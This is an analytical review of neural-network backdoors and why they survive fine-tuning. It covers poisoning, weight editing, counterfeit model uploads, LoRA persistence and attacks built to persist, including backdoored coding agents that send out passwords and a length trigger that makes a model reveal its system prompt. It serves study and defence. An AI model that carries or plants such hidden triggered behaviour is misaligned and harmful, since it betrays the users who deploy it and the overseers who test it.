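# Backdoors that survive fine-tuning, and the limits of detecting them in neural networks

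## What a backdoor is and how it reaches models that others reuse

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or condition. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Security researchers also call backdoors "trojans". A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a backdoor does not stand out among them the way a malicious line can in source code.

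Research on these backdoors took shape in 2017 with two papers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and receives a network with a backdoor. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who alters someone else's published model without seeing the original training data, then republishes it. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme named TrojAI to build detectors for such models. The evaluators trained 19,264 networks for the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

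### Two requirements, and a test that checks only one

Gu and colleagues wrote the attacker's aims down as two conditions. Let $F_{adv}$ be the network that the attacker delivers, $F^*$ the network that an honest trainer would have delivered, and $D_{valid}$ the data that the user has kept back for testing. The first condition is

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{adv}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*,$$

which means that accuracy on the user's test data reaches whatever level $a^*$ the user demands. The second concerns every input $x$ that carries the trigger:

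$$\arg\max F_{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F^*(x).$$

Here $\arg\max$ picks the class to which a network gives the highest probability, and $l(x)$ is the class the attacker wants. So the backdoored network outputs the attacker's class where the honest network would output a different one.

Real attacks seldom work on every triggered input, so researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. An attacker needs both to be high. The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, according to IARPA's public description of its *TrojAI* programme, or accidental failures will make people suspicious. It need not be artificial, though. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that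 makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

The two numbers diverge in the traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues trained a network to sort US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They then trained further versions on data in which some stop signs had a small sticker and were labelled "speed limit". All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits (ASR) |
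|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Backdoor, picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Backdoor, picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Suppose a user tests the yellow-square version on 1,000 ordinary signs. It gets about 893 right, compared with about 900 for the network without the backdoor. Scores on a test that size vary by about nine signs in either direction by chance, so the user can't infer anything from the gap of seven. The user never sees the figure that matters, 90.3%, because no sign in the test set has a yellow square. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

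The backdoors did have some effect on accuracy on clean images. In the bomb version, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, though the overall average mostly hides the drop. To notice it, a user would have to check each class separately and compare the results with those of an equivalent network without the backdoor, and a user who had that network would have little need for the backdoored one.

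A network of fixed size and design can learn a second, secret task. Gu and colleagues illustrate the combined behavior by imagining one network that classifies signs, another that only looks for the sticker, and a last layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker cannot add the extra network because the user has specified the design, but training on the doctored data finds weights that let the ordinary network do both jobs.

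### How people reuse models

Most organisations cannot afford the computing needed to train a large network from scratch, so they adapt a pretrained model that another party has trained and released. Adapting the model by training it further on new data is called fine-tuning, or usually transfer learning when the new task differs from the original one. How much of the original model remains depends on the method used.

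In full fine-tuning, the user continues training the pretrained model and every weight can change, but a short run on a modest amount of data may not move the weights far from their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and storage, because the user has to update and store a complete set of weights for each new task.

Retraining only the last layers takes less computation. Early layers in an image network detect general features, such as edges and shapes, that are useful for almost any picture, so the user freezes them and replaces the layers that turn those features into an answer. Gu and colleagues turned their US sign classifier into a Swedish one this way, and the sticker still caused errors.

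Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune language models. The user freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction that the network adds to it, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension of 8 as typical of its set-up. With these values, the user trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers and leaves 16,777,216 unchanged. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

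Both cheap methods therefore hand the original weights on, unaltered, inside the new product.

### The ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the output the attacker wants. The model learns this pairing along with its intended task. The attacker may have no control over the training code or the weights, and in some versions of the attack doesn't control the labels either, so an honest developer can unknowingly release a backdoored model.

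Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs have changed. In their first experiments, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues succeeded with backdoored images making up 10% of the training set. Reese and colleagues cite later attacks that worked with 1%, and in one setting with 0.005%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue for counting poisoned documents instead of measuring their percentage. They pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and found that an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset. If so, the poisoned share needed to attack the largest of these models is about forty times smaller than for the smallest, and a larger dataset does not protect a model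 by diluting the poison.

An attacker could also plausibly get the documents into the training data. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 conference talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve new content to everyone who still downloads from it. The developer could in principle inspect the data, but nobody reads hundreds of billions of tokens. The downstream user usually sees only the finished weights and whatever the developer discloses about the data's sources.

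An attacker who has the model itself can add a backdoor by altering its weights, without access to its original training. Liu and colleagues started from a published network, generated synthetic inputs to replace the training data they lacked, and retrained part of the network so that a trigger they designed produced the output they wanted. This took minutes to hours. Across five applications, including face recognition and steering a car, the altered networks made on average 2.35% more errors on the original test data, and the trigger worked nearly every time. Later methods skip the retraining and edit chosen weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one, BadEdit, which used 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts to put backdoors into language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, often with an attack success rate near 100%.

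The downstream user receives a network with the same design and size as the original but different weights. Someone who also has the original can see that the weights differ, but that alone doesn't show whether the change added a backdoor, because every legitimate fine-tune changes the weights too.

The attacker can also hide the behaviour in the network's architecture, for example in a doctored activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers). The user can detect this change by comparing the network definition with the published design, which is why TrojAI left it out of its tests.

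An attacker who has altered a model still has to get people to use it, and can easily do so by imitating a trusted name. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name EleuterAI. The real developer is EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on a public benchmark, ToxiGen, but that benchmark is about toxic language and wouldn't be expected to detect a false fact about the moon landing. The planted fact was also not a full backdoor, since anyone who asked who first walked on the moon would get the wrong answer. Huynh and Hardouin work for a company that was building a product to certify where models come from, and they acknowledge that the trick relies on a user's typing mistake.

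A case from May 2026 suggests how far such mistakes can spread. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of a model that OpenAI had released the month before. The counterfeit carried a nearly word-for-word copy of OpenAI's description and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. According to The Hacker News (2026), it had reached the site's list of trending models. An accompanying script contained ordinary malware that stole information from Windows machines. The case shows that a counterfeit model can spread through a public repository, but it is not evidence of a backdoor in anyone's weights. Reese and colleagues, who ran detectors on models from public repositories, also found no coordinated backdoor attack.

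In this last route, the attacker controls the account, the description and the files, which is nearly everything the user looks at before downloading. Even when better evidence is available, people may ignore it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks, and found a model whose published checksum (a short fingerprint used to confirm that a file is intact) did not match the file provided. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch, which Gu and colleagues attributed to an innocent update.

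### Backdoor, adversarial example, error

A model can misread a stop sign without having a backdoor, and much of the difficulty in detecting backdoors is distinguishing them from other causes of error.

A sticker can lower a network's accuracy even if the network has no backdoor. In *BadNets*, a sign classifier without a backdoor misread about 10% of clean signs. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on the test images, it misread 18%, presumably because the squares made the signs harder to read. A network with a backdoor meant to produce any wrong answer misread 98.7% of the same images. Judging whether a network has been tampered with therefore requires considering the size of the drop in accuracy and how an untampered network performs with the same sticker.

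An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues mention an attack of this kind on road signs, by Evtimov and others, in which the attacker designs stickers to exploit weaknesses in such a model. A backdoor attacker instead picks any sticker, perhaps an inconspicuous one, and makes the network respond to it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adversarial examples require control only over inputs to a model already in use, whereas a backdoor planted by poisoning also requires control over training data. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any cure for adversarial examples, reasoning that neural networks are meant to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially.

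These definitions depend on the model's history, but a detector has only the finished model. Suppose it finds a small patch that makes a network classify every image as a speed-limit sign. The patch could be a planted trigger or an adversarial pattern that works on many images, and researchers have also built backdoors that use adversarial patterns as triggers. Training that nobody has tampered with can also produce something very like a trigger. For example, a network that has seen cows only on grass may mistake grass for a cow. TrojAI's term for such weaknesses is "natural trojans". Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and that many were simple misclassifications. The evaluators tried to make the test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out more, but the confusion persisted.

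In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), programme manager Kristopher Reese said that planting a backdoor is relatively easy and that finding one can be harder, especially in larger models. Someone who adapts a downloaded pretrained model may still need a detector, because the adaptation will change the model but may not remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues found that simply continuing to train a network on new data tends to change its weights too little to override what it already does. This made it harder for them to plant a backdoor, and it may also make it harder for a user to overwrite one. The questions for the user are whether their own training removes the backdoor and, if it does not, whether they can find it.

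## Why ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the user's data. If the trigger never occurs in that data, those errors contain almost no information about the backdoor, and training can leave the weights the attacker set mostly unchanged. Training can also remove the backdoor by accident. Experiments show both outcomes, sometimes with the same attack on two models of different sizes.

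### What the gradient leaves alone

At each small step of training, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on some examples. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. A weight with a gradient of zero does not change.

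Here is a model small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first term computes the ordinary output, and the second is the backdoor. In the second term, $u$ picks out the trigger, $b$ is a threshold, and $a$ is the strength of the effect. Suppose $x$ has two parts, a useful feature $x_1$ and the amount of yellow sticker in the picture, $x_2$. The attacker sets $u = (0, 1)$, $b = 0.5$ and $a = 10$. A clean picture has $x_2 = 0$, so the second term is $10 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5) = 0$. A picture with the sticker has $x_2 = 1$, so the second term adds $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ to the output.

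Now the user fine-tunes on clean pictures. Write $e$ for the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the output, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = e\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = e\,a\,\mathbf{1}[u\cdot x > b]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -e\,a\,\mathbf{1}[u\cdot x > b].$$

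On a clean picture, $u\cdot x - b = -0.5$, so the gradients for $a$, $u$ and $b$ are all zero, however large the error is. Fine-tuning on clean pictures therefore changes only $w$. Using more of them or raising the learning rate doesn't change $a$, $u$ or $b$, so the sticker still adds 5 afterward.

Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever its gradient. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step multiplies a weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the result is

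$$(1 - 10^{-5}\times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.999.$$

The weight $a$ falls from 10 to 9.99. If $u$ and $b$ shrink in the same proportion, the sticker adds about 4.99 instead of 5. At this rate, halving a weight would take roughly seven million steps.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) argues that fine-tuning real image and speech networks leaves the weights of neurons that are dormant on clean inputs unchanged, because accuracy on those inputs does not depend on them. *BAN* (2024) also attributes the backdoor's survival to clean data not activating it. Gu and colleagues had already seen such dormant neurons in their backdoored US sign classifier. In its last convolutional layer, the type of layer that extracts visual features, three groups of neurons fired only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not change the other neurons' activity.

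In a real network, unlike the toy one, a trigger neuron may respond faintly to some clean inputs, so its gradient is small but not zero. The layers that feed it can also change during fine-tuning. An experiment in *Fine-Pruning* allows a rough check of how much dormancy matters. It includes two versions of each backdoor. In one, the attacker trained the network in the usual way, and the backdoor ended up mostly in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. In the other, the attacker forced the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. If dormancy protects a backdoor, fine-tuning should do more damage to the version with shared neurons.

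| Network | Idle neurons: ASR before and after fine-tuning (%) | Shared neurons: ASR before and after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.1 → 92.1 | 89.9 → 41.9 |
| Speech | 77.0 → 43.5 | 78.0 → 52.0 |
| Faces | 100 → 0 | 99.8 → 0 |

The traffic-sign backdoor survived better in idle neurons than in shared ones, as the theory predicts. The speech backdoor survived slightly better in shared neurons. The face backdoor disappeared in both cases, although the theory predicts that it should have survived in idle neurons. The gradient argument therefore explains how a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular one will.

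### Frozen layers, small changes and spare capacity

If a user freezes part of the network, whatever the attacker put there stays. *BadNets* was an early test of this, in 2017. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic sign classifier, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a US classifier that had no backdoor.

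| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on signs with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |

The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The user would have had no warning, because the backdoored network scored higher than the clean one on signs without the trigger. Still, the backdoor was much weaker than the original, which made the US network misclassify nearly every sign with the trigger. The trigger neurons in the frozen layers still fired in the Swedish network, but the user had discarded most of the link between those neurons and a wrong answer.

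The toy model suggests why some effect remained. The new layers start from random weights, and clean Swedish signs hardly ever activate the trigger neurons, so the connections leading out of those neurons probably keep their random starting values. When a sticker activates the neurons, those connections feed noise into the classifier. In a further test that fits this explanation, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, compared with 68.3% on clean ones. Multiplying by 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%, but the network was then 13 points worse on clean signs than one without a backdoor, and a user might well have rejected it.

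Even when no weights are frozen, fine-tuning may change them little. A backdoored model usually does well on clean data already, so the loss is low from the start and there is little to correct. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that the sizes of neurons' weights hardly changed during ordinary fine-tuning, and suggests that the low initial loss is the reason. A model can have little to learn even from a new kind of data. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) report that BERT, a small language model they had backdoored on film reviews, classified reviews of consumer products with 86% accuracy before any fine-tuning on them.

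A shortage of data could also explain small changes, so the experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) used all the clean data available. The models still tended to stay in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", a neighbourhood of weights where the loss is low on both clean inputs and the attacker's triggered inputs. The clean loss doesn't push a model out of this region, because every point in it performs equally well on the inputs that a user without the trigger can test.

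Large networks also have spare capacity that a backdoor can use. In *Fine-Pruning*, a defender deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those that clean inputs activate least. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the neurons had been removed, and accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original. Most of that layer was unnecessary for the user's task, so a trigger detector could occupy it without interfering. Reese and colleagues report that in the large models of the TrojAI programme, the traces of a backdoor in the weights became statistically insignificant, which also suggests that a backdoor needs very little of a network. Spare capacity is helpful but not required, as the backdoors in shared neurons show.

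### Why many simple backdoors fade

The toy backdoor is safe from fine-tuning only as long as clean inputs stay below its threshold. Suppose the user's new task includes yellow objects, with $x_2 = 0.8$. The hidden unit then outputs 0.3, and the backdoor adds 3 to the answer on a clean picture. If the answer was otherwise right and the loss is half the squared error, then $e = 3$ and the gradient for $a$ is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. Training on each such picture pushes $a$ down, so the user weakens the backdoor without knowing it exists, just by correcting mistakes about yellow objects.

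Training can also override a backdoor while leaving its parameters $a$, $u$ and $b$ unchanged. If $w$ changes until the first term is −5 or lower on the relevant pictures, the sticker's +5 no longer determines the answer.

A standard approximation covers all these cases. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, $g_c$ for the gradient of the loss on clean data, and $g_b$ for the gradient of the backdoor loss $L_b$, which is low when triggered inputs produce the attacker's output. After one step on clean data with learning rate $\eta$,

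$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b\cdot g_c.$$

The clean step weakens the backdoor when the two gradients oppose each other, making their product negative, and strengthens it when they point the same way. In the first version of the toy model, $a$, $u$ and $b$ contribute nothing to the product, so only changes in $w$ can affect the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used this kind of analysis to identify two properties that might help a backdoor survive: its initial strength, which is the term $L_b(\theta)$, and the compatibility of the two gradients. They then compared models that differed in one property while the other stayed roughly constant, and each property was associated with a higher attack success rate after clean fine-tuning. The success rate at release is a crude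 measure of strength. Two models that always pick the most likely output may both produce the attacker's output every time, even if one gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.999. Their losses are 0.51 and 0.001, and a much smaller drop in probability would make the first backdoor fail.

How often do simple backdoors fade in practice? Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three existing kinds of attack on small language models, as baselines for P-Trojan, an attack of their own that they designed to last. They define persistence as

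$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{ASR after fine-tuning}}{\text{ASR at release}}.$$

The backdoors made a model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared in a film review. The BadNet baseline uses a fixed string of rare words as its trigger, BadNet-CE searches for trigger words that make the backdoor easier to learn, and BadEdit changes the weights directly. The user first fine-tunes on clean film reviews, then on programming and maths problems mixed with more clean reviews. All figures are percentages.

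| Model | Attack | ASR at release | Persistence after clean reviews | Persistence after code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | BadNet | 100 | 70 | below 30 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| | BadEdit | 69 | 70 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| | BadEdit | 53 | 100 | 98 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion | BadNet | 87 | 5 | 2 |
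| | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| | BadEdit | 49 | 100 | 100 |

By the end of fine-tuning, no backdoor created by poisoned data kept as much as 30% of its original success rate, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the plain BadNet backdoor disappeared in the first round. BadEdit was the exception, but it worked on only about half of triggered inputs to begin with, so a persistence of 100% means that it still works on about half. It also left the smallest model correct on only 70% of clean reviews, compared with about 90% after the other attacks.

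The table also shows why it is risky to predict whether a backdoor will survive from the state of the model at release. BadNet-CE had a perfect success rate in all three models, but after the same clean-up it kept 91% of it in one and 4% in another. Gradients are also of limited help. BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, even though Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.20 between its clean and backdoor gradients, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). A positive similarity implies that clean training should strengthen the backdoor, but this approximation holds for one small step, and fine-tuning takes thousands. They also measured the gradients at the last layer's outputs rather than over all the weights.

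Later training damages a backdoor most when it teaches the model something new about inputs similar to the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) put a second, known backdoor into models that already had one. Across 115 runs, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original always either disappeared or had its trigger begin to set off the new backdoor's action. The model also used the same phrase to acknowledge triggers of the same type, so the overlap may lie partly in that phrase. Ordinary users would not knowingly train a model on triggers, but the experiment shows how overlap makes overwriting more likely.

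### What the outcome depends on

More clean training usually weakens a backdoor, with diminishing returns. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. It worked every time at release. After 3,000 updates on clean programming tasks, it worked 8% of the time in a model of 3 billion parameters, 20% in one of 7 billion and 7% in one of 30 billion. Further training on the same data reduced the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model, with some fluctuation, but did not bring it to zero. Each figure rests on 100 triggered inputs, so the gap between 7% and 8% is not meaningful, and there is no sign that bigger models retain backdoors better. The result for the largest model is also doubtful because planting the backdoor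 had cut its score on ordinary programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, which most users would notice.

A backdoor that has faded to a 20% success rate, or even 7%, may still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Stealing passwords, for example, only has to work once.

The distance between the old task and the new one has a less predictable effect. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, code and maths, removed most of the backdoor that remained after fine-tuning on clean reviews. Luong and Chen found nearly the opposite when they planted backdoors in three language models using one dataset and then fine-tuned on another. The table gives the mean attack success rate over the three models and two triggers, with the range in brackets, after full fine-tuning and after LoRA.

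| Backdoor planted on → user fine-tunes on | ASR after full fine-tuning (%) | ASR after LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews → other film reviews | 36 (9–78) | 98 (87–100) |
| Film reviews → product reviews | 55 (20–100) | 96 (84–100) |
| Film reviews → grammatical acceptability | 100 (98–100) | 100 (100–100) |

Full fine-tuning did the least to remove the backdoor when the new task differed most from the original one. The dormancy argument may explain this, because sentences from a grammar exercise should activate the backdoor's film-review features less than other film reviews do. But the result in the last row may overstate how well the backdoor survived, because the comparison includes no model without a backdoor. The attacker's target was label 0, which marks an unacceptable sentence in the grammar dataset, and the triggers were a stray meaningless token and an unrelated sentence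 about a film. Inserting either one might lead even a model with no backdoor to label a sentence unacceptable.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) gives a cleaner example of a backdoor that survived a change of task. The researchers used the length of the input as the trigger, so no word in it looks suspicious. They trained a model on programming data to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, whenever the user's message passed about 64 tokens. Just above that length, the attack worked every time. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news stories from the AG News dataset by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had started out clean, a difference too small for users to notice.

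Dormancy can't be the whole explanation here. News stories often run past 64 tokens, so some of the clean data probably met the length condition while training the model to do something harmless. The backdoor may have depended on the programming context or the system prompt as well as on length, a combination the news data did not include. Or it may have survived because a language model has to track position whatever its task, so fine-tuning would be unlikely to remove the information the trigger relies on. Wen and colleagues' test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

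The choice of method makes the most consistent difference. In every pairing in Luong and Chen's comparison, LoRA left the backdoor at least as strong as full fine-tuning did, and usually much stronger. Because LoRA never alters the original weights, it cannot erase anything in them. It can only add a correction large enough to outvote the backdoor. Luong and Chen worked out how large for a simplified, linear model. Let $\sigma_{pre}$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the greatest factors by which the pretrained weights and the correction can stretch an input. Suppose that on a triggered input the pretrained weights favour the attacker's class by $\rho_{bd}\,\sigma_{pre}$, and that the correction favours the right class by at least $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta$, where $\rho_{bd}$ and $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measure how well each is aimed. Multiplying the correction by $s$ restores the right answer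 once

$$s > \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

If the correction and the pretrained weights are equally well aimed and the weights are twenty times stronger, the user would have to multiply the correction by more than twenty. In the models that Luong and Chen examined, the correction was far weaker than the pretrained weights in every layer. They attribute LoRA's failure mainly to this weakness and to poor aim, rather than to the small number of trainable parameters. Some of their results support this explanation. For one trigger in BERT, other low-rank methods reduced the success rate to between 35% and 56%, while LoRA left it at nearly 100%. For the second trigger, however, those methods did no better than LoRA.

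A higher learning rate produces a larger change. In the toy model, it acts on the backdoor's own weights only through decay. Over 10,000 steps, they would shrink by about 10% at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, compared with 0.1% at $10^{-5}$. In a real network, a higher rate also changes everything else more, including the features that feed the trigger neurons. Luong and Chen isolated the effect of size by training a LoRA correction normally and then multiplying it. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate multiples, then dropped sharply past a certain point. At 128 times the original size, the correction also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* likewise links a greater distance from the starting weights with a lower success rate. But the user cannot tell where the drop occurs, because measuring the attack success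 rate requires examples of the trigger, which the user does not have.

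## Backdoors designed to survive or to appear after adaptation

An attacker who expects users to fine-tune a model can design the backdoor with that in mind. Some designs store the backdoor in weights that fine-tuning barely changes, and others use a trigger that ordinary training reinforces. In a third group, the released model behaves normally and the backdoor appears only after the user adapts the model. All of these designs depend on the attacker's guess about the user's data, task or training method, and most have failed in tests where the guess was wrong.

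### Storing the backdoor where fine-tuning changes little

A simple backdoor ties a trigger to one of the model's output classes. If the user replaces the last layer to recognise different classes, the backdoor loses its target. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, avoided this by tying the trigger to features, the numbers that a layer inside the network passes on to the next. Write $F_K(x)$ for the output of the first $K$ layers on a picture $x$, $\Delta$ for the trigger, and $x_t$ for a clean picture of the class the attacker wants. The attacker trains the network so that

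$$F_K(x + \Delta) \approx F_K(x_t).$$

Any classifier the user puts on top of these layers receives nearly the same features in both cases, so it gives nearly the same answer. The attacker then deletes the target class from the model's outputs and releases the model.

Yao and colleagues called a backdoor latent if its target class is added only when the model is adapted. Their example is a face-recognition network with no class for Elon Musk. If Tesla later adapts the network to recognise people including Musk, training the new last layer on Tesla's own clean photographs links Musk's features to his name and completes the backdoor. A detector that checks the released model's classes one by one cannot find the target, because the target is not yet among them. The attacker can also infect many companies' models with one release, or pick a target who may become valuable years later.

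A latent backdoor works only if the user adds the class that the attacker guessed and leaves the first $K$ layers frozen. The attacker has some control over the second condition, since whoever releases a model usually recommends which layers to freeze. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tried, only training more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, though this may reduce accuracy. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack success rate of a latent backdoor drops from 99% to 0% when the user trains every layer.

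BadEncoder, a later attack by Jia and others, applies a similar idea to image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features without naming classes. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker trains the encoder so that pictures containing the trigger produce features close to those of the target class. Jin and colleagues count BadEncoder among the attacks that survive fine-tuning but often leave the released file visibly compromised.

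In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that hardly change during fine-tuning even when the user freezes nothing. They worked with vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how far each component's weights moved, how much of that movement affected the loss, and how much the component's outputs changed. The components that process images and language moved 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce the movements or read the robot's own position. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor only into the stable components. The trigger is an everyday object in the scene, such as a blue mug.

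Zhou and colleagues compared INFUSE with BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model. These are the average attack success rates after users fine-tuned on clean data:

| Model and test | INFUSE (%) | BadVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO simulator | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO simulator | 85.9 | 45.2 |
| SpatialVLA-4B, SimplerEnv simulator | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 79.8 | 36.6 |

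BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, so this test evaluates it outside the conditions it was designed for. A comparison within INFUSE is better evidence that a backdoor's location affects whether it survives. After fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate was 42.2% when Zhou and colleagues had trained it into all components of OpenVLA-7B, but 10.8% when they had used only the components that fine-tuning changes most.

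The figures for the real robot need some unpacking. Let $S$ and $S_{tr}$ be the share of tasks that the backdoored robot completes without and with the trigger, and $H$ and $H_{tr}$ the same shares for an honest robot. Zhou and colleagues define

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{S_{tr}}{H_{tr}}\right)\cdot\frac{S}{H},$$

capped at 100%. One task was to pick up an object and put it in a box. The honest arm managed this 18% of the time. The backdoored arm also managed 18% without the trigger, but 2% with it, so the formula gives $(1 - 2/18)\times(18/18) = 88.9\%$. The trigger spoiled 16 attempts in every 100, and the other 82 would have failed anyway. The formula also counts every kind of failure, so a high score doesn't establish that an attacker can make the arm perform a chosen movement.

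Zhou and colleagues also had an advantage that a real attacker might lack, because they identified OpenVLA's stable components by fine-tuning on the same LIBERO tasks and robot recordings that they later used to test persistence. The SpatialVLA result is some evidence that the attack can work without matching data, since the user's fine-tuning data there came from a different collection than the data used to plant the backdoor. But the 10.8% figure suggests that the backdoor would fail if a user substantially retrained the image and language components, because this would overwrite the weights that hold it.

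### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

An attacker can also expect fine-tuning to change the weights and try to influence how those changes affect the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) does this with a method called RIPPLe. Clean training strengthens a backdoor when the backdoor's gradient $g_b$ points the same way as the clean gradient $g_c$, so RIPPLe adds a penalty whenever $g_b$ and the gradient of the expected fine-tuning oppose each other. This steers the attacker towards weights from which clean training will not remove the backdoor.

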